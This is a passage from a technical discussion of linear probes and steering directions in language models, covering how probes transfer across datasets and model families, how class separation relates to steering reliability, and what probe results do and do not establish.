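A successful probe is still informative, even though decoding a property doesn't show that the model uses it. Brink and colleagues trained probes on AttriWiki prompts without conflicts, and these probes also worked on ParaRel prompts. They should have failed there if they had learned only the wording of their training set, and they can't have learned just to detect a conflict, because their training data had none. Shih and colleagues found similar transfer for a related property, how authoritative a claim in the prompt sounds.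 Directions transferred between facts about states and facts about countries had AUROCs of at least 0.995 and kept about 90% of the separation.

Separation and steering are also related, even if the best directions for them differ. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 datasets about the behavior and personality of language models and found that steering was more reliable when the two classes were better separated along the steering direction. A high AUROC for the mean difference is therefore some reason to expect an intervention along it to work. A high AUROC for LDA is a weaker reason, because it can come largely from noise removal.

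Agreement across models is also evidence that the probes don't depend on accidents of one model's training. Brink and colleagues got similar results in three model families. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between models with a linear map fitted only on neutral text, and the probes kept most of their performance. The mean difference transferred less well as a steering direction, with 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own mean difference. It did worse than the transferred probe in 11 of 12 cases, although imperfect maps may account for part of the loss.

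These results show that the hidden states probably contain a signal that is not specific to one dataset or model, but they don't establish what the signal represents. All the models received the same prompts, so the signal could be a property of the text, such as whether the passage supports the answer, which might be decodable in every model and transfer just as well. Yen's comparison with random directions also raises the possibility that a high AUROC on new data does not depend on the particular direction the probe learned.

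The results also don't show whether the model uses the signal. This matters less for a monitor than for a theory of how the model works, because a reliable by-product of recall would still show that recall took place. But if the model doesn't depend on the signal, a later training update could change or remove it without visibly changing the answers.
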